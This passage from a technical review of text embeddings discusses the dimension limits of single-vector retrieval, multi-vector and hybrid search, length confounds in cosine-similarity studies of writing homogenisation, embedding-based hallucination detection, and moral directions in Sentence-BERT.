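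Real encoders fell far short of this. After fine-tuning on 700 LIMIT queries, DistilBERT had a recall of 4.5 per cent on the remaining 300. Qwen3-Embedding had 6.8 per cent, although it had learned the training queries perfectly. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps one vector per token, reached 99.8 per cent. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, Qwen3-Embedding's recall was 98 per cent on the training queries and 25 per cent on new ones.

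Wikum and colleagues conclude that the query encoder is the main obstacle. The test with ideal queries doesn't quite support this, because meaningless document vectors would pass it too. If each profile had a random vector of 768 numbers, the sum of any two would have a cosine of about 0.7 with both and below 0.2 with nearly all the others, so an ideal query would always exist. The high scores with ideal queries rule out too few dimensions as the cause, but the document vectors may still lack the information in a form that any query encoder could use. The fine-tuning also used only 53 to 135 training queries for each BRIGHT category.

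Wikum and colleagues also prove that some search tasks are hard to learn even when a small network could do them perfectly. In their example, the correct documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from certain hidden lists, so changing one word can change the answers completely. A learner given only averages over the training data, which is roughly how gradient-based training works, would need exponentially many averages to beat chance. A learner with access to individual examples could solve the task quickly using linear equations. They call the task contrived, and real queries rarely behave like this.

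Researchers still disagree about how much fine-tuning on LIMIT helps. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, cite a study in which fine-tuning closed much of the gap between single-vector and multi-vector models, contrary to both experiments above. Different training queries or negatives may explain the conflicting results.

The theorem by Weller and colleagues is correct, but LIMIT is not an example of it. The limit on dimensions is more likely to matter when queries have hundreds of answers. TREC-COVID, one of the 20 datasets, has about 490 relevant documents per query. Even the best query vectors found for it reached a recall of only 49 per cent with DistilBERT's 768 dimensions and 74 per cent with Qwen3-Embedding's 2,560. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the two encoders differ in more than vector length and the method may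 miss the best possible query vector.

### Longer vectors in ordinary search

For common queries, extra dimensions soon stop helping. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained BERT encoders of several sizes to produce vectors of 32 to 12,288 numbers. They measured the contrastive loss for picking a relevant passage out of 256 random ones, and found that it closely follows

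loss = A / D^α + δ

where D is the number of dimensions and the other symbols are constants fitted to each encoder and dataset. For a 12-layer BERT on a set of web queries, A is 96.42, α is 1.33 and δ is 0.342. The formula then gives a loss of 0.90 with 48 dimensions, 0.40 with 256, 0.36 with 768 and 0.34 with 4,096.

A larger network often helps more than a longer vector. On the same queries, an 8-layer model with 256 dimensions did better than a 4-layer model with about 8,000. Someone with limited storage may therefore get better results from a larger encoder with shorter vectors. The pattern was less regular on legal questions and descriptions of scientific papers, which were unlike the training data. Some encoders got worse as their vectors grew.

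Random passages are mostly easy to reject, so this loss is weak evidence of how well a model handles the finely overlapping result sets in LIMIT. Killingback and colleagues checked some of their results with ordinary search measures on MS MARCO, and those scores also improved with dimension, in a similar but less smooth trend.

### Rerankers

A reranker, such as a cross-encoder, re-sorts the top candidates and isn't limited to one vector per document. When Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 core profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly.

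However, a reranker can only sort what the first search finds. On the full LIMIT collection, the best single-vector encoder had 18.9 per cent of the correct profiles in its top 100, so even a perfect reranker of those 100 could not raise recall above that. With BM25's candidates, the limit would be 93.6 per cent. Encoders that supply a reranker should therefore be compared by their recall at 100 or 1,000. As Velev notes, the usual benchmark scores depend mostly on the very top results and don't show which system provides the best candidates.

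### Several vectors per document

In ColBERT and its successors, each query vector looks for its best match among the document's token vectors, and the score is the average of these matches:

score = (1/m) Σ_i max_j (q_i · p_j)

Here q₁ to q_m are the query's vectors and the p_j are the document's. If a query has one vector for "black" and one for "linen", and their best matches in a document are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is their average, 0.85. If the document is about a black cotton shirt and the best match for "linen" is only 0.2, the score drops to 0.55. A long list of other features in the document doesn't lower the score, because each query vector counts only its best match.

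Agarwal and colleagues prove that this design can be far more compact for queries with several conditions that each allow alternatives, such as a garment that is (black or navy) and (linen or cotton) and (slim or regular). The maximum handles "or" because one acceptable option is enough for a good match, and the average handles "and" because it drops when any condition fails. In their construction, a document that meets all m conditions scores 1/√L, where L is the number of options per condition, and one that fails any condition scores at most (m − 1)/m of that.

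For these tasks, the length of a single vector must grow exponentially with m, while the total size of the multi-vector representation grows only in proportion to m⁶. The theorem describes how these sizes grow, not how large they are in practice. Even for two conditions, each document in the construction is a string of about 770 million bits.

Their benchmark, ANDOR, is a more realistic version of the idea, but the theorem doesn't cover it. It has 50,000 product descriptions, and each query has seven to nine conditions and two correct products. Without fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT's recall@2 was 81 per cent higher than that of the best single-vector encoder, a Cohere model. After fine-tuning on ANDOR, its recall@2 was on average about twice that of Qwen3-Embedding and Snowflake Arctic, and its recall@100 was 58 per cent higher.

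The fairest comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce either a single vector or multiple vectors from the same network. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned both outputs together, and the multi-vector version still had 105 per cent higher recall@2 and 62 per cent higher recall@100. This comparison controls for the network and the training data but not for storage. At 128 numbers per token, a 100-token description takes 12,800 numbers, compared with 2,048 for Jina's single vector, so some of the advantage may come from storing more.

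Using several vectors per document does not guarantee better results on ordinary search. ColBERTv2, a multi-vector model, scored 49.0 on BEIR, above the single-vector model Contriever but well below GTE-large and NV-Embed-v2, which also use single vectors. The case for multiple vectors is strongest when a document must meet all of several separate requirements in a query.

### Weighted vocabularies and hybrid search

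SPLADE keeps the form of keyword search but learns the weights. It gives each document a weight for every item in BERT's vocabulary, and most of these weights are zero. It can give weight to words the document doesn't contain, so a text about automobiles can match a search for "car". SPLADE-v3 had the best MS MARCO score of all 33 systems and beat BM25 by eight points on BEIR. It took 117 milliseconds per query on MS MARCO.

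Hybrid search runs both a keyword system and an encoder, then merges their results. A common method gives each document 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A document in tenth place on both lists gets 0.029 points, more than one that is first on one list and fiftieth on the other (0.025). Hybrid search is attractive because the two systems have different weaknesses. On LIMIT, BM25 failed when synonyms replaced the original words, while the encoders failed even when the query and document used the same words.

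Velev compared the tenth of queries that each system handled worst, and measured the overlap between two systems by dividing the number of queries in both worst tenths by the number in either. On MS MARCO, recent general-purpose encoders had an overlap of about 0.5 with one another, so any two shared about two thirds of their worst queries. Systems of different types generally overlapped less, so Velev recommends combining them, but did not test such hybrids. SPLADE-v3 was an exception. Its worst queries were much like those of the encoders, so it may add less to an encoder than BM25 does.

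Low overlap doesn't guarantee a gain either. SimCSE and DPR had an overlap of only about 0.1 with most other systems, but they are so weak at search that merging in their results would probably make the combined results worse.

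## Similarity scores as a measuring instrument

A search engine uses similarity scores only to rank documents, which the user then reads. Researchers also report the scores themselves as results. They take a rising average cosine between forum posts as evidence that people are writing more alike, or a high cosine between an answer and its source as evidence that the answer is accurate. Usually nobody reads the thousands of texts behind such a number, so researchers can easily miss that something else raised the score.

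### Comment length mistaken for convergence

Studies of whether AI makes writing more uniform often compute the mean cosine between all pairs of texts from one group or period. If the n text vectors have length 1 and add up to s, this mean is

H = (s · s − n) / (n(n − 1))

For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the sum s is (1.6, 0.8) and s · s is 3.2. The mean pairwise cosine H is then (3.2 − 2)/2, or 0.6, which is the cosine of the only pair. In a large collection, H is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector, so any component that all the vectors share raises it.

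*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined an earlier study by Liu of two political forums on Reddit, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. That study averaged the token vectors of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT with no similarity training. Similarity among conservative users of r/AskConservatives had been falling since 2019, but after December 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out, it rose 0.0081 above its earlier trend. Similarity among liberal users of r/AskALiberal moved much less, so it looked as though AI was making conservatives in particular write more alike.

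Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words from the same 6.06 million, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and computed H at each length. The commenters and topics stayed the same, so only length could change the result much.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Mean cosine as the same comments grow from 10 to 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | rises from 0.904 to 0.968 |
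| BGE-base | 0.520 | rises from 0.452 to 0.612 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.111 | stays between 0.125 and 0.151 |

DeBERTa's increase of 0.064 is eight times the reported break. Similarity training lowers the baseline and leaves more room for differences in content, but it doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length. BGE is trained for similarity, yet its score rose by 0.16, and only all-mpnet-base-v2 was nearly flat.

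In the study, comments by conservative users of r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same length. Shorter comments get lower cosines with DeBERTa, so the score fell until 2022 and then levelled off. The original analysis fitted a straight line to the scores from the years of decline and extended it. Once the comments stopped shrinking, the score was above the extended line, and this gap was interpreted as a sudden increase in similarity.

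To estimate how much of the result comment length could produce, Liu and Shu ran a placebo test on a sample of 915,225 comments. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length from anywhere in the sample. This preserved each month's mix of lengths but removed its topics, authors and political leanings. In the real data, the conservatives' shift after 2022 exceeded the liberals' by 0.0089. In the placebo data, the difference averaged 0.0072 over 50 repetitions, or 81 per cent of the reported asymmetry.

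Short comments may also differ from long ones in content, so the placebo doesn't fully separate the effects of length and content. To separate them, Liu and Shu took one pool of 8,000 long comments and cut them to match each month's lengths, so every month drew on the same content. This reproduced 78 per cent of the asymmetry with DeBERTa and 96 per cent with BGE, although BGE's original asymmetry was not statistically significant.

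The statistical test also produced too many false positives. In simulations with no break in December 2022 and no change in comment length, it still found a significant break in 10 to 15 per cent of runs, two to three times the expected rate. When one group's comments became 30 per cent shorter in the first two years, the false positive rate rose to 55 per cent with DeBERTa and 70 per cent with BGE, but stayed at 10 per cent with all-mpnet-base-v2.

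Liu and Shu's preferred correction computes H separately for five bands of comment length and averages the results. After this correction, the asymmetry was no longer significant with any of the three encoders. With all-mpnet-base-v2 on the full 6.06 million comments, the estimate was zero to two decimal places.

The corrected measure did show a convergence, but it was between conservatives and liberals and came before ChatGPT. In r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022 and then stayed flat. A classifier also became worse at telling the groups apart, with its AUC falling from 0.69 to 0.57. Liu and Shu chose this measure after discovering the problem with the old one, so they only describe the convergence in these forums and don't try to explain it.

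### Longer answers and shared news

On Stack Exchange, the same error arose from a change in the opposite direction, an increase in length. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers from eight sites. After November 2022, the DeBERTa score rose by 1.6 standard deviations on both Super User and Unix & Linux, technical sites where people might well have started pasting in answers from ChatGPT. But answers also got longer, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. The placebo rose even more, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations respectively, so length can explain the whole increase.

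The size and direction of the length effect varied with the encoder and the texts. Length strongly affected BGE's similarity scores on Reddit but hardly affected them on Stack Exchange. With all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity fell as the answers grew to about 40 words. A researcher therefore can't correct for length using someone else's estimate of the effect.

News can also raise similarity scores, because people discuss the same subject without necessarily saying the same things about it. In the weeks of 30 American political events, comments from different threads became more similar in both forums, and the effect had gone by the sixth week. The largest jump in r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023. A period with a few dominant stories can therefore look like one in which opinions or styles converged.

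Other studies may have the same problems. Liu and Shu rated 31 studies of homogenisation by their encoder and design. Four of the five that used language models without similarity training were exposed to the length effect. Among studies that used sentence encoders or commercial embedding services, five of the nine that compared periods were exposed, but none of the 14 that compared texts from a single period was. The ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgement and show only where an error could arise. Whether a particular result is wrong depends on how text lengths changed in its data.

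### How centring reversed a real effect

Liu and Shu show that centring, which subtracts the average vector from every text to remove a shared component, can make things worse. They re-analysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, published in 2024, in which people wrote short stories with or without ideas from a language model. The stories of writers who saw one AI idea were more alike than those of writers who saw none. Liu and Shu found the same effect with all three encoders, even DeBERTa, because random assignment had kept the two groups comparable in most other respects.

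After centring, the cosines gave the opposite result with every encoder. The AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the others, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

The reversal comes from renormalisation, the step that scales the centred vectors back to length 1. Suppose two AI-assisted stories have the centred vectors (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), and two unassisted stories have (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3). The AI-assisted stories are closer together, 0.2 apart compared with 0.6, but their cosine similarity is lower, at 0 compared with 0.6. They are so close to the average that subtracting it leaves very short vectors, and renormalisation magnifies the small differences between them.

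In the real data, the AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, partly because two thirds of the stories in that average came from the AI conditions. The squared distance of each story from the average of the other stories in its group, measured without renormalisation, avoids the problem because centring doesn't change it. This measure recovered the original effect.

### Checks on a similarity trend

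Liu and Shu recommend several checks for studies of this kind:

- Report the average cosine of random pairs and how much of the score comes from a single direction. In the Reddit data, one direction accounted for 99.9 per cent of the DeBERTa score, which left almost no room for meaning.
- Use several encoders, all trained for sentence similarity, and several starting dates. The original Reddit result was no longer significant when the baseline began in 2021 instead of 2019.
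- Compare texts within bands of similar length, and avoid renormalising after centring.
- Run the equal-length placebo and report it beside the main result. It reuses the existing embeddings, so it costs almost nothing.
- Estimate how much of the trend comes from a dominant topic.
- Run the whole analysis on artificial data with no effect, to find out how often it reports one.

The original study had passed many robustness checks, including some with different statistical designs and time intervals. None of these checks could reveal the problem because they all used the same similarity scores.

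These checks can rule out some wrong explanations, but they can't establish that a score measures what the researcher intends. For that, the score has to predict something outside the embeddings. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, wanted to measure how much people differ in what they mean by the same word. They asked 125 people for short definitions in a standard format and used three encoders to compare the definitions. The format avoids many of the differences in length and setting that affect forum posts.

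The researchers then tested whether the embeddings could predict the same person's judgements about what falls under a concept. The predictions were right 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and a ceiling of 89.3 per cent set by people's own consistency. The embeddings therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over guessing. This supports using them to compare groups or concepts, but they are too imprecise to establish what one individual means by a word.

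### Finding false answers

Many AI systems answer questions by retrieving documents and having a language model write a reply from them. The reply may contain a hallucination, a statement that is false or that the documents don't support. One check that needs little compute is to measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reply and the documents, and flag replies with a low score.

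Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested this idea by choosing a threshold that would catch about 95 per cent of hallucinated answers and counting how many faithful answers it also flagged. When the false answers were correct answers to other questions, a combination of embedding, NLI and word-level scores flagged no faithful answers. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written the false answers, nearly every method failed.

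| Method on HaluEval | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with BGE-base | 94% | 100% |
| Cosine with OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 95% | 100% |
| Cross-encoder trained for search | 95% | 99% |
| Two NLI models combined | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67% | 7% |

Flagging 94 per cent of answers at random would wrongly flag 94 per cent of the faithful ones, so the cosine did worse than chance at this threshold. The language model's false-alarm rate was low partly because it caught fewer hallucinations. But when Sinha relaxed the embedding threshold to catch 67 per cent of hallucinations, the same share as the language model, the cosine still flagged about 78 per cent of the faithful answers. The cross-encoder probably failed because it was trained to judge relevance, and a false answer can be as relevant as a true one.

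*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result on the same benchmark, HaluEval. The cosine similarity between question and answer separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.748 for an NLI model. Both results can be correct, because Marín compared answers with the question and Sinha compared them with the source documents. Together they show that a score on HaluEval is weak evidence of how well a method detects falsehood in general.

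HaluEval also seems unusually easy for Marín's method. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the true and false answers to the same question had an average cosine of 0.10, about the same as two random Reddit comments. For a harder test, Marín asked a non-expert to answer 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming from memory, then paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69 to 78 per cent of these pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 88 to 97 per cent on HaluEval.

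Marín suspects that the encoders score high on HaluEval because instructing a model to write something false leaves traces in its answers, but the study's own results count against this. When Marín instructed a newer language model to write false answers to the 212 questions, the encoders scored 73 to 76 per cent, no better than they usually did on the human answers. Something else about HaluEval's answers, perhaps their form or length, must make them easy to tell apart.

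The accuracy of cosine similarity depended more on the kind of error than on who made it. It was right 88 per cent of the time in subjects where wrong explanations tend to borrow vocabulary from a neighbouring field, for example by describing gene editing as a way to correct protein folding. It was right only 57 per cent of the time in subjects where wrong answers keep the standard form of a correct one, as with a false description of a database command. One person wrote all the human answers, so the percentages might differ for other people's mistakes.

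Cosine similarity does even worse on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with popular false ones, it had an AUC of 0.365, so the false answer was usually closer to the question. Logistic regression on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín suggests that the classifier learned to recognise style rather than truth, because the true answers in this dataset are longer and more cautious.

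NLI did poorly in these tests too, with an AUC of 0.536 on the human answers and 0.311 on TruthfulQA. But Marín gave the NLI model only the question and the answer, and a question does not entail any particular answer. When the first text contains the relevant facts, NLI can work well, as it did when Li and colleagues used it to check propositions against sentences.

Access to the language model's internals can also help. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) compared sentence-embedding cosines with probes trained on the internal states of the model that wrote the answers. The best cosine measure had an AUC of 0.41, and the best probe had 0.86. Counting shared words did about as badly as the cosine (0.42).

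Embeddings are more useful for checking whether a model's answers agree. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) samples several answers to the same question, compares them with BGE, and treats disagreement as a sign of hallucination. Its average AUC over 30 combinations of models and datasets was 0.793, at least as high as that of methods that compare the answers with NLI. It works best when only nearly identical embeddings count as similar, which may be why it avoids some of the problems above. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear reliable, and sampling several answers takes more computation than checking one.

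### Credit for ignoring the signal

Systems that reconstruct speech from brain recordings rarely recover the exact words, so researchers often evaluate them with BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meaning. BERTScore matches each token vector in one text with the most similar token vector in the other and averages the cosines, rather than comparing sentence embeddings.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, scored a few fixed phrases as if a system had decoded them from brain recordings. The phrase "the the" got a BERTScore of 0.87 and "I don't know" got 0.80, although both had word error rates above 95 per cent. An earlier study had reported about 0.84 for text decoded from actual brain signals, so a score of 0.84 can't show that a system used the signal. The token vectors that BERTScore compares probably have a high baseline similarity, as DeBERTa's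 averaged vectors do, so researchers need to compare a system's score with the score of a fixed or random output.

Length was also misleading in a test of predicting the next word from brain recordings of whole sentences. The system was right 90.6 per cent of the time with real signals and 66.3 per cent with random noise of the same duration. The duration helped to identify the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues made all recordings equally long, accuracy fell to 5.1 per cent with real signals and 1.5 per cent with noise.

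They recommend a task with a definite right answer, such as identifying which three-second audio clip a person was hearing. Their best model chose correctly from 1,464 clips 44 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for guessing. This is much clearer evidence than a high BERTScore that the recordings contain information about the speech.

### A moral direction in Sentence-BERT

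Some researchers use a single direction in the embedding space as a scale. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a direction that runs from wrong to right. They put verbs with positive, neutral and negative associations, such as "help", "love", "lie" and "steal", into questions like "Should I lie?". They then embedded the questions with a large Sentence-BERT model and averaged the vectors for each verb.

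Principal component analysis then found the direction m along which these averages varied most. The moral score of any new phrase with embedding u is

score = u · m

divided by a constant so that "kill people", the most extreme phrase, gets −1.

To test the scores, they asked 29 students and 234 online participants yes-or-no questions about the same actions. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with those of the online participants. In these examples, the human scores run from −1 if everyone answered no to 1 if everyone answered yes:

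| Action | Sentence-BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The scores depend on more than the verb, since "killing time" is rated acceptable. But "eating meat" scores almost the same as "eating humans", and "helping old people" is barely positive. The high correlation probably arises mostly because the scores separate widely approved actions from widely condemned ones. Schramowski and colleagues note that the scores are hard to predict within each group.

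The direction also depends heavily on which verbs are chosen. It accounts for 25.6 per cent of the variance among the chosen verbs. With random verbs, the leading direction accounted for 14.7 per cent on average and correlated at most moderately with the human answers. Schramowski and colleagues therefore found that when the verbs already differ morally, this difference shows up as a direction that also works for new phrases, not that morality is the main axis of the whole space.

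Such a scale can be useful without being a good measure of morality. Schramowski and colleagues used it to filter the words that GPT-2 could choose next. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in ten attempts fell from 29 to 7 per cent for harmless prompts, and from 71 to 31 per cent for prompts that invited toxic text. Filtering only requires the scale to catch most of the worst cases, but studying moral attitudes also requires accurate scores in between.

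### Other languages and countries

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the method in five languages. They translated the verbs and questions and compared models before and after training on NLI data in the style of Sentence-BERT. XLM-R is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The figures are correlations with the answers online participants gave in the original study.

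| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, average of tokens | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R after NLI training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| One model per language, average of tokens | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| One model per language after NLI training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Calling this simply a moral direction in BERT is misleading, because NLI training makes a large difference. The information may well have been there before that training, since multilingual BERT reached 0.65 in English with plain averages. But in most of the models without it, the leading direction reflected something else.

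The human answers all came from the same English-language survey, so the high correlations don't show that the models encode the moral views of Arabic or Czech speakers. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore also ran a standard moral questionnaire through the models. The scores did not match average answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China, even after the researchers reworded questions that contained negations.

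They also looked at film subtitles that got very different scores from their translations. Single words often explained the difference. "Traitors like you!" was scored as positive in English, probably because of "like you". XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a clearly positive score, perhaps because of the English word "gift". These are the most extreme cases from a large collection, so they show a type of error but not how common it is.

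The choice of training data can remove cultural differences from similarity scores. Hämmerl and colleagues tested an existing multilingual Sentence-BERT model that had been trained to give translations of the same sentence similar embeddings. Its moral scores were almost the same in all five languages. A researcher who used this model to compare cultures might conclude that they agree, even though the training had made similar scores nearly inevitable.

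In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) used only English but added country names, as in "getting a divorce in [country]". They compared the scores with two surveys of moral attitudes, one covering 55 countries and the other 40. Sentence-BERT's scores again had a correlation of 0.79 with the original English ratings, but they were much less accurate for particular countries. They were somewhat better at identifying which topics people disagree about. In the larger survey, the spread of the scores across countries had a correlation of 0.62 with the spread of the survey answers, but the smaller survey showed no significant relationship.

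### More than one kind of wrong

A single scale from wrong to right also can't distinguish an unfair act from a disloyal one. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) tested whether sentence embeddings separate five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They used about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled with these virtues and the corresponding vices.

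Park and colleagues found that neither an existing SimCSE encoder nor one trained on the tweets without labels clearly separated the categories in two-dimensional plots. When they trained with the labels, the categories separated clearly. Tweets about care then had an average cosine of 0.81 with one another and 0.05 with tweets about cheating, although these figures come from the training data. They conclude that an encoder needs human labels to learn the distinctions. Their evidence supports this for distances between embeddings, but a two-dimensional plot can fail to show differences that a linear probe would detect.

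It is also uncertain whether the original direction tracks morality or just pleasant and unpleasant language. Sentence-BERT captures sentiment well, and most of the verbs that defined the direction would fit a scale of emotional tone equally well. Two recent studies have tried to separate morality from tone in the internal states of general language models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) took a direction that distinguishes moral questions from questions about other norms and added it to the internal states of 14 models. When the models made judgements, this did not affect moral cases in particular, and its main effect was a more negative tone.

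*Value Entanglement* (2026) found that some models confused how moral a sentence is with how grammatical it is. Emotional tone alone generally did not reproduce this confusion, so tone is not the whole explanation. To separate tone from morality further, the study combined immoral acts with pleasant details and moral acts with unpleasant ones. Similar sentences could test whether the direction in Sentence-BERT measures morality. If it does, a cheerful description of a theft should still get a low score.
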